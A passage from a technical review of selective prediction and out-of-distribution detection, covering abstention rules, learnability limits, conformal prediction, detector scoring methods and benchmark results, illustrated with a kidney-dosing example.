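so the recommendation fails the requirement, and the system should abstain. A system that checks the two numbers separately would let it through.

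The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. Without this assumption, the probability could be anywhere from 0.93, if the failures never happen to the same patient, to 0.96, if the model errs only on patients whose tests no longer hold. Assuming independence therefore again gives a value close to the cautious end.

The calculation also assumes that a dose based on lapsed evidence is always wrong. If such a dose has a probability r of being right anyway, the total becomes 0.931 + 0.04r, which reaches 0.95 when r is about 0.47. For a drug that nearly everyone takes at the same dose, r could be higher than that, in which case the system should answer.

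The 97% has to come from cases where the evidence was still valid. If the held-out patients included some with outdated tests, in the same proportion as on the ward, the 97% already reflects the errors those tests caused, and multiplying by 0.96 would count those errors twice.

Combining the two probabilities shortens the validity window. If the model is right 97% of the time, the evidence must still hold with a probability of about 0.979 for the combined probability to reach 0.95. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a day, the window shrinks from 12.3 hours to about 5. If the model is right only 95% of the time, the window is zero, so even a minute-old test is slightly too old.

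### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar inputs

A model's stated probability estimates how often an answer is right for similar cases from the training distribution. If that distribution has no similar cases, the estimate has no basis. Nobody has measured how often a model trained only on adults is right about children, but Chow's rule would still accept the boy's dose because the model's 97% confidence exceeds the threshold.

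Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that a fixed confidence threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions on such inputs. They derive a better rule by counting three costs:

- a wrong answer on a familiar input, with weight 1 − c_in − c_out
- abstaining on a familiar input, with weight c_in
- answering an unfamiliar input, with weight c_out

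Let p be the probability of the likeliest answer, calculated as if the input were familiar. Let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be how common the input x is among familiar and unfamiliar cases. The lowest total cost comes from abstaining when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × P_out(x) ÷ P_in(x) > c_in

and also whenever P_in(x) is zero. If c_out is zero, this reduces to Chow's rule, with c equal to c_in ÷ (1 − c_in).

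The rule is easier to read with numbers in it. With c_in at 0.04 and c_out at 0.16, dividing through by 0.8 gives:

answer if p ≥ 0.95 + 0.2 × P_out(x) ÷ P_in(x)

The confidence threshold now depends on the input. An input that is a tenth as common among unfamiliar cases as among familiar ones requires a confidence of 97%. If that ratio is above 0.25, the system abstains even when p is 1. For the boy, P_in(x) is zero because the training distribution contains no children, so the system abstains whatever the confidence score.

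Nobody knows P_out(x), because it describes inputs that developers have not collected. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two substitutes. Developers who have only familiar data can use the score from an existing OOD detector. Those who can also collect unlabelled inputs from a deployed system, which mix familiar and unfamiliar cases, can train a model to estimate the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that the size of the errors in these estimates limits the extra loss from using them, so how well the rule works depends on the detector's accuracy.

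Neither term in the rule includes the age of the evidence, so a system using it would accept the man's dose even though his test is three days old. A designer can account for age by multiplying p by the probability that the evidence still holds. In the earlier example, that probability falls to 0.931, and the system abstains even if the ratio is zero.

Thresholds set on held-out data have a similar weakness, because they are valid only for the mix of inputs in that data. Suppose a designer chooses the 80% row in the table, which has a selective risk of 1%. After deployment, 5% of the inputs belong to a class missing from the model's list of answers, and half of these pass the threshold. Out of 1,000 inputs, the system answers 760 familiar ones with about 8 errors, and 25 unfamiliar ones that are all wrong. Selective risk rises to about 4.2%, although the model and the threshold haven't changed.

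Liang and colleagues argue that designers should measure coverage and selective risk on the inputs a system will meet in use, including new classes and familiar classes in new conditions. In their view, OOD detection is a weaker goal than avoiding errors, because even a perfect detector lets through mistakes on familiar inputs, and an imperfect one also rejects inputs that the classifier would have got right. Their argument is convincing, but measuring this way requires a test set that resembles future use. They leave building that set, and choosing a threshold from it, to later work.

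### What no detector can guarantee

To screen out unfamiliar inputs, a system must be able to recognise them, but developers usually have only familiar examples to train it on. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when such training can succeed. They consider a collection of possible situations, each with a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution, and the proportions in which the two are mixed. Detection is *learnable* for the collection if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection.

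If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable. The obstacle is overlap, which means that some inputs can come from either distribution. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. An algorithm that sees only familiar examples produces the same detector whatever π is, and the error rate of that detector is a straight line in π:

(1 − π) × error on familiar inputs + π × error on unfamiliar inputs

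The lowest achievable error rises and then falls as π increases, so a straight line cannot match it. Suppose the classifier makes no mistakes on familiar inputs. When π is 0, accepting everything gives no errors, and when π is close to 1, rejecting everything gives almost none. In between, the overlap makes some errors unavoidable. The best treatment of an ambiguous input therefore depends on the share of incoming inputs that are unfamiliar, and the training data contain no information about that share.

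Removing the overlap doesn't solve the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, proves that with ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable for all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. It also proves similar impossibility results for AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. AUC does not depend on π, so not knowing π can't be the only obstacle.

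Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection can be learned, even if the detector can be arbitrarily complex and the size of the training set is not limited in advance. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and those examples are consistent with a gap containing either familiar inputs that the sample missed or unfamiliar ones.

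*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that even a detector built with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution does no better than chance on some unfamiliar distribution. Such a detector reduces each input to a single score, such as how probable the input is. Many different inputs share the same score, so some unfamiliar distribution always produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, it also flags 5% of inputs from that unfamiliar distribution.

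Suppose, for example, that a temperature sensor normally gives ten different readings equally often, then gets stuck on one of them. A detector that scores each reading by how common it is will miss the fault, because the stuck reading is common in normal operation. A check that compares successive readings would catch it quickly. The proof by Zhang and colleagues shows that every detector that judges one input at a time has blind spots. It does not show that all such detectors are useless or that they all have the same blind spots.

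### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Detection becomes learnable again if the designer can assume more about the data. Garov and Chaudhuri start from the assumption that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and work out what each further assumption adds:

| Further assumption | Is detection learnable? | Can the designer know in advance how much data is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
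| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The density of the familiar inputs, or of the unfamiliar ones, changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known size |
| The familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents | Not with two or more features | No |
| The familiar inputs fill such a region and have a density | Yes | No |

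The easiest case to follow is one with a known distance τ, where every unfamiliar input is farther than τ from every training example. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so a detector that accepts only those inputs never accepts an unfamiliar one. As the training set grows, it accepts nearly every familiar one.

The guarantee holds only if τ is correct. Suppose the training patients are all 18 or older, and the designer assumes that anyone the model can't handle is more than five years from them in age. The detector would reject the nine-year-old boy but accept a 14-year-old boy, who is four years younger than the youngest training patients. Real ages have no gap at 18, and the designer can't learn that from a sample of only adults.

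Fang and colleagues also identify an exact condition that applies when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each familiar distribution, a single detector must do nearly as well as possible on both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Far-OOD image detection, where the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, can meet such conditions. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

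Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the data have favourable properties, such as a gap. This is plausible, but it means a high score transfers only to uses where the same properties hold. Familiar data alone cannot confirm an assumption about unfamiliar inputs, so the designer has to justify it from knowledge of the task.

### Conformal prediction

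Conformal prediction provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being correct. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of answers, made large enough to include the true one with a chosen probability. The *miss rate* is the share of sets that leave out the true answer, and α is the target for it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the common "split" version, which works like this:

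1. Train a model on part of the data, and set aside other cases with known answers.
2. Measure how far the model's prediction is from the truth in each set-aside case.
3. Find the limit that a share 1 − α of these errors does not exceed.
4. For a new case, give every value that lies within this limit of the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's filtration rate, 99 patients were set aside, and α is 10%. The 90th smallest error among those patients is 12, so the system adds and subtracts 12 from each new prediction. A prediction of 86 gives a range from 74 to 98. The whole range is above the cut-off of 50 for the full dose, so the system can recommend that dose. A prediction of 55 gives a range from 43 to 67, which includes the cut-off, so the system abstains.

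The guarantee requires the new patient and the 99 others to be *exchangeable*, meaning that the 100 patients were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 errors. This argument works for any model, but a poor model's ranges will be too wide to be useful.

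The 90% is an average over all patients and isn't guaranteed for those who receive a recommendation, because the misses may be concentrated among them.

Neither patient in the running example is exchangeable with ordinary adults who have fresh tests. The boy comes from a different population. The man resembles the set-aside patients, but the prediction errors for those patients don't reflect the change in his kidneys since Monday.

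Gibbs and Candès describe a method by Tibshirani and colleagues that relaxes the requirement for some kinds of change. It weights each set-aside case by how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were before. If children make up 1% of the set-aside patients but 5% of current ones, each child's error has a weight of 5. The method needs an accurate estimate of this ratio, which is harder to get when each case has many features. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) addresses this problem. The relation between inputs and correct answers also has to stay the same. If no set-aside patient is a child, no weighting will produce a valid range for the boy.

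Another method, by Cauchois and colleagues, widens the sets enough that the guarantee holds for any new distribution within a chosen statistical distance of the old one. It avoids estimating the ratio, but someone has to choose the distance without data from the new distribution. If the distance is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the system will abstain more than necessary.

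### Guarantees when the data keep changing

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in the same paper, drops exchangeability altogether. The system makes a series of predictions and finds out the true answer after each one. It then adjusts a working level, α_t, which takes the place of α when it calculates the next set:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the latest set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers α_t, which tends to widen the next set, while a hit raises it a little, which tends to narrow the next set. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so α_t stays steady when one set in ten misses.

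The long-run miss rate approaches α however the data change. The proof uses the fact that α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every possible value and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. Because α_t stays within limits, the sum of all the adjustments does too, and after T predictions:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) ÷ (T × γ)

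With the same settings and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181 ÷ T. After 10,000 predictions, the average miss rate is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. After only 1,000, the bound is 18 points, which would still allow a miss rate of 28%. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

In tests on real data, the method did much better than this bound requires. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of share prices, with a target miss rate of 10%. The version with a fixed α missed far too often during some periods, including for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed near the target. They chose to highlight four shares on which the fixed version clearly failed, but they report that the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

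They also predicted county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, ordering the counties from east to west to imitate election night. The fixed version's miss rate jumped whenever the results moved to a new time zone, but the adaptive version's did not. But adaptation did not make up for a poor measure of error. When they stopped scaling the volatility errors by the size of the prediction, the adaptive version's miss rate also moved well away from 10%.

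These results are averages over hundreds of predictions, so they are a poor guide to any single one. Suppose a hospital system makes one prediction a day and misses 36 times in a year, or about 10% of the time. All 36 misses could fall in a single six-week outbreak, making six out of every seven predictions wrong during that period. The system would still meet its long-run guarantee, but it would have given almost no protection to anyone who relied on it during the outbreak. A system could even meet the target by giving every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

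Gibbs and Candès prove a result about single predictions, but only for data that follow a particular statistical model and change slowly. Even with no change at all, their bound at γ = 0.005 allows the miss rate for a single prediction to typically differ from the target by 5 percentage points. With a 10% target, the miss rate might therefore be 5% at some times and 15% at others.

The method also corrects only for mistakes that have already happened. If the boy is the first child in the series, his set depends on how the system did with the adults before him. If his set misses the right answer, the next patient gets a slightly wider one, even if that patient is an adult whose case the model handles well.

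The true answer has to arrive after every prediction, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers as an open problem. In a hospital, doctors learn the true state of a patient's kidneys only if someone repeats the test. They are more likely to retest patients who worry them, so the recorded misses would not be a fair sample of all misses. The system would receive no correction for patients like the man, whom nobody retests.

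## How detectors score unfamiliar inputs, and what benchmarks show

A detector of unfamiliar inputs usually gives each input a single numerical score and compares it with a threshold. The impossibility results prove that no scoring method works for every kind of unfamiliar input, so researchers have proposed dozens and compare them on collections of images. Most of this research uses images because pictures that belong to none of a classifier's classes are easy to find.

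### Scores from the classifier's output

The last layer of an image classifier produces one raw number per class, the *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the *maximum softmax probability* in 2016 as a baseline for later detectors. It is the probability a classifier assigns to its most likely class, and a system abstains when it is low. The method works on any trained classifier and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as highly competitive.

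Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose one image produces the logits (8, 2, 1) and another produces (3, −3, −4). Every logit in the second set is 5 lower, so the differences are the same, and both images get a maximum softmax probability of 0.997. The *energy* score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the overall level:

energy = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

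The first image has an energy of about −8 and the second about −3. Classifiers tend to produce larger logits, and therefore lower energies, for images like the ones in their training data, so the second image's higher energy suggests that it is less familiar. But ordinary training optimizes a classifier to separate its own classes and does not force the logits of an unfamiliar image to be small.

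### Distances between features

The layer before the logits outputs a longer list of numbers, the *features*, which summarise what the classifier has extracted from the image. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record the features h of each one.
2. Calculate the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together.
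3. For a new input, calculate the *Mahalanobis distance* to every class average.
4. Take the smallest distance and reverse its sign, so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

score = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each distance relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and one class average is at (0, 0). An input at (3, 0) is 1.5 standard deviations away, so it scores −2.25. An input at (0, 1.5) is half as far in plain distance but 3 standard deviations away, so it scores −9.

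The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud. *Nearest-neighbour distance*, which Sun and colleagues applied to this problem in 2022, drops that assumption. The detector scales all feature lists to the same length, finds the k-th closest training image to the new input, and uses the distance to it:

score = −‖z − z₍k₎‖, where z = h ÷ ‖h‖

When k is 1, a single mislabelled or odd training image can make a strange input look familiar, so designers use a larger k. The method resembles the detector that accepts only inputs within a known distance τ of a training example, but that detector's guarantee doesn't apply here, because two images that look nothing alike can have nearly the same features.

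### Training on example outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich took a different route in 2018 with *outlier exposure*, which changes the classifier itself. The developer collects images from outside the known classes and trains the classifier to be unsure about them. Li and colleagues write the training objective as

loss = average of CE(f(x), y) over familiar images + α × average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

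CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for the gap between the predicted probabilities and a target. For a familiar image x, the target is its label y. For an outlier x′, the target is an equal probability for every class. The factor α sets the weight of the second term. With three classes, predicting one third for each class on an outlier gives a cross-entropy of 1.10, the lowest possible value, while predicting (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) gives 3.08. After this training, the maximum softmax probability should be low on inputs that resemble the outliers.

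### Why a density model can prefer unfamiliar images

A detector can use a deep generative model of the training images to estimate a probability density p(x) for an input image x, and flag the image if its density is low. This method can miss unfamiliar images because such models can give them higher densities than familiar ones, as Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, had reported by 2019.

One reason is that the densest point in a distribution can be a place where almost no data lie. Suppose the training images have 1,000 pixels, each varying independently around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. The log density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared deviations. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical training image and zero for a plain grey rectangle, so the rectangle has the highest density. It still almost never occurs, because vastly more of the possible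 images are noisy than are close to plain grey. Unfamiliar images with less contrast, with a standard deviation of 0.5, have squared deviations that add up to about 250, so their log density is about 375 higher than that of a typical training image. A detector that flags low densities would accept them even if its model of the training images were perfect.

A detector can also flag images with unusually high densities, so that it accepts only *typical* images. This would catch both the grey rectangle and the low-contrast images. But Li and colleagues point out that researchers define typicality in several ways, which lead to very different detectors, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

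The more basic problem is that the best detector needs the ratio of two densities, p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x), and a generative model provides only p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model, centred on 0, ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one about 86% of the time. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, does so about 92% of the time, because it rates larger numbers as less familiar, which happens to be the right rule here.

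With real images, too, density models that fitted their data better were not reliably better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. As Li and colleagues deliberately degraded a density model of classifier features, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Larger generative models of celebrity faces fitted the faces better but were not consistently better at detecting photographs of animals and vehicles as unfamiliar.

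### Measuring a detector

*AUROC*, another name for AUC, is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds. If three familiar inputs score 9, 7 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 2, the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

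A deployed system has to use one threshold, so researchers also report the *false positive rate at 95% coverage*, or FPR@95. They set the threshold τ so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which *MM++* (2026) expresses as

P(score ≥ τ | familiar) = 0.95

and then count the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts as well. Lower is better. This "coverage" refers to familiar inputs only, unlike the coverage of a whole system. Some papers reverse the roles. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, treat unfamiliar inputs as the positive cases, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same detector, and AUROC is the same either way.

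*AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures how well a classifier avoids wrong answers by abstaining. It averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a classifier gives four answers, and in order of falling confidence they are right, right, wrong and right. As coverage rises from one answer to four, selective risk is 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, for an average of 0.15. If the wrong answer had been the least confident, the average would have been 0.06. AURC penalises a confident error very heavily, because at low coverage a single error is a large share of the answers given. A newer variant, AUGRC, reduces that effect by dividing the errors by all inputs instead of only the answered ones.

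### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A detector that scores reasonably well on benchmarks can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 95% of the ordinary inputs and catches 70% of the unfamiliar ones. It would flag 495 ordinary inputs and 70 unfamiliar ones, so about 88% of its alarms would be false.

| | Accepted | Abstained on | Total |
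|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 9,435 | 565 | 10,000 |

The system abstains 565 times, and 495 of those abstentions (88%) are false alarms. Even if a detector caught all 100 unfamiliar inputs at the same threshold, 83% of its abstentions would be false alarms. AUROC and FPR@95 don't show this because they treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, so they don't depend on how common each kind is.

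A detector can be worth using even when a large share of its alarms are false. Suppose the system would answer every unfamiliar input wrongly and every ordinary one correctly. It then withholds 565 recommendations to avoid 70 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong recommendation is more than about eight times as harmful as a missing one. If only 0.1% of inputs are unfamiliar, it withholds about 507 recommendations to avoid 7 wrong ones, and a wrong recommendation has to be more than about 72 times as harmful. A hospital that considers a wrong dose 20 times as harmful as a missing one should use this detector in the first case but not in the second.

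### OpenOOD and the absence of a winner

Before common benchmarks existed, researchers tested their detectors on different data, and some tuned them on the test images. OpenOOD standardized the datasets and kept separate images for tuning. Version 1.5 covers about 40 methods on four sets of familiar images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, ImageNet-1K contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROC × 100, with near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

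| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | not tested |

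ASH (2023) removes the weaker features and rescales the rest before calculating a score. It is the best of these methods on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Energy clearly beats the 2016 baseline on far-OOD ImageNet images, but the two perform about equally on near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best across datasets.

Outlier exposure scored high on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 because its training outliers resembled the images in one of the near-OOD test sets. Both sets came from the same large image collection, though they had no classes in common. On far-OOD images, which resemble the outliers less, nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better without training on any outliers.

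An average can also hide opposite results. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports far-OOD results by dataset for the same kind of ImageNet classifier. On close-up photographs of textures, Mahalanobis distance scored 89.8 and the softmax baseline 82.4. On photographs of plants from the iNaturalist collection, Mahalanobis distance scored 63.7 and the baseline 88.4, so a designer who tested only on textures would have picked the worse method for plants.

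OpenOOD separated near-OOD from far-OOD differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. It sorted the CIFAR test sets by content, and the softmax baseline does worse on the far group than on the near group for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet classes were too varied to sort that way, so OpenOOD grouped those test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors, which makes near-OOD harder on ImageNet partly by definition.

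Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) re-ran six of its methods with new code on the same ImageNet classifier and largely reproduced the published results. Four methods matched the near-OOD figures to within 0.02 points, and the far-OOD differences were mostly below 1.3 points. Newer detectors use models such as CLIP, which are trained on images paired with text. One of these, in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), scored 96.7 on the far-OOD textures but only 84.2 on NINCO, a hand-checked near-OOD set.

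### How rankings change with the network and the shift

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), at the University of Delaware, try to explain why the rankings keep changing. Their benchmark, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (revised May 2026), compared 20 scores on two types of network. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch in three different ways, and they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They used four sets of small images as the familiar inputs and repeated each training run five times.

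They sorted the unfamiliar test sets into near, mid and far groups by their CLIP distance from the familiar images, then ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC. Because small differences in rank can arise by chance, they reported groups of top scores that did not differ significantly in a statistical test, rather than a single winner.

| Task | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
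| Finding errors on familiar images | Softmax-based scores | Softmax-based scores |
| Near shift | Energy, largest logit | No consistent leader |
| Mid shift | Energy and scores based on class averages or decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far shift | Scores based on class averages, boundaries or neighbours | Scores based on what the main feature patterns leave out, among others |

Reconstruction error compresses an input's features to the main patterns in the training data and measures how much is lost. In the comparison, it ranked first in all three mid-shift results on the transformer but was not among the main winners on the convolutional network. The type of network also mattered in the OpenOOD results. ASH, the best method on one ImageNet network, got much worse on transformers, while a variant of Mahalanobis distance improved.

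Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute these changes to the arrangement of the features. In some networks, training pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster and spaces the clusters evenly, which favours scores that measure the distance to a class. They tested the idea by training a simple model to predict the best scores from eight measurements of this geometry. They trained it on VGG-13 networks, then used it to shortlist scores for ResNet-18, a different convolutional network, without giving it any unfamiliar images for that network. Compared with always using the best fixed score, the shortlists cut the gap to the ideal choice by 51% for near shifts, 67% for mid and 84% for far.

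Those percentages somewhat overstate the method's performance because the comparison uses only the best-performing score from each shortlist. The shortlists contained about four to seven scores on average, so a designer would still have to choose among them. The prediction also covers only one transfer between two convolutional networks.

"Near" may not mean the same in the two benchmarks either. The Delaware study draws its unfamiliar images from six collections, and OpenOOD classes three of them (house numbers, scenes and textures) as far-OOD for CIFAR. A fourth contains resized scene photographs, a type the OpenOOD team left out because visible artefacts make the images trivial to detect.

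### When the benchmark images are wrong

Mistakes in benchmark labels can greatly change a detector's score. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), one near-OOD benchmark included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. The detector correctly rated those images as familiar, so its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. Fixing the mistake raised it to 0.911.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) turned such mistakes into a test. It started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two trained annotators examined each image using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures from similar classes, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. In total, 655 images showed something identifiable from outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb,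 a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 belonged to a known class after all, and the annotators could not settle the other 980.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on eight classifiers, and every combination accepted most of the 655 unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The best combination, a refined Mahalanobis score on a large network pretrained without labels, accepted 64.4%. The best score on ResNet50, an older and smaller network, accepted 80.2%. Even detectors built on models that link images to text accepted at least 51%.

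In the base-rate example, a detector that accepts 64.4% of unfamiliar inputs would catch about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and still raise 495 false alarms. But the images behind the 64.4% figure are harder than most that a system would encounter, because people had already checked each one and accepted it as a member of a known class. The result better reflects how detectors perform on lookalikes, which matter for recommendations because people are unlikely to notice them without help.

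### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues think that better scores will not solve the problem, because a supervised classifier learns to separate its own classes and should not be expected to recognise anything else. In their main example, a developer trains a classifier on cats and dogs and then shows it an airplane. The classifier never had to learn the features that make airplanes different, so if the image happens to contain the features it uses to tell cats from dogs, it may confidently label the airplane a cat or a dog.

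Similarly, a detector that receives only the adult kidney formula's output cannot identify the boy's 95 as a child's result.

Distance scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

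They also estimated how well any distance score could do. For several ImageNet networks, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier given the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar ones in advance. On hard test sets, even the oracle misclassified some images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but their oracle could only draw a flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might do better. They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the useful directions were different for each unfamiliar dataset. Directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will turn up.

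Confidence scores such as softmax and energy measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to pick, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them. Li and colleagues found that the scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also just as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images. At the usual threshold, confidence scores accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks.

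Li and colleagues then examine the standard remedies. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most new classes, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes in new conditions, such as altered or degraded images. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about a model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist, and in their experiment detection got worse as the training set grew.

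### Replies to the critique

One reply to the critique follows from Liang and colleagues' view that avoiding errors matters more than detecting novelty. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which predates the critique, makes the related point that the usual evaluation leaves out the network the detector is supposed to protect.

Some of the failures that Li and colleagues report may be less serious than they look. In one test, a text classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs in a different collection, SNLI. But SNLI has the same kind of task and the same three possible answers, so accepting those pairs may have been correct. A classifier that is unsure about a photograph containing two known objects also has a reason to abstain, even though the photograph is familiar.

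Lu and colleagues treat misclassification detection, which means finding wrong answers on familiar inputs, as a separate task from OOD detection. The Delaware results support this distinction, because the softmax-based scores that were best at finding ordinary errors were mostly not the best on unfamiliar images. A system that has to avoid both kinds of wrong answer may need two scores.

However, this reply does not resolve the airplane case. The input is unfamiliar and the answer is certainly wrong, but the classifier is confident, so a detector of likely failure also misses it.

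A network trained on more than cats and dogs should handle the airplane better. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because a network trained on airplanes, fish and furniture learns features that distinguish them. Their most extreme examples use networks with two or three classes, and the problem should be milder with a thousand. But even with DINOv2, a large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error on a hard near-OOD set was still above 5%, and actual detectors did considerably worse. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images, the best pretrained network beat ResNet50 by about 16 percentage points but still missed nearly two thirds.

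Broad pretraining also makes the benchmarks harder to interpret. A class missing from ImageNet's 1,000 labels may well have appeared in the pretraining data, so a good score on it might come from the network already recognising the object. That score wouldn't show how the network behaves on something that didn't exist when it was trained.

The critique gives good reason not to rely on a narrow classifier's own scores to detect differences it was never trained to distinguish. It is a weaker argument for abandoning these detectors, since several reach an AUROC above 90 on far-OOD photographs, and a check that catches gross mismatches with little computation is useful. For the boy, the formula's stated age limit is a more reliable check than any of these scores.

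### From benchmark to deployment

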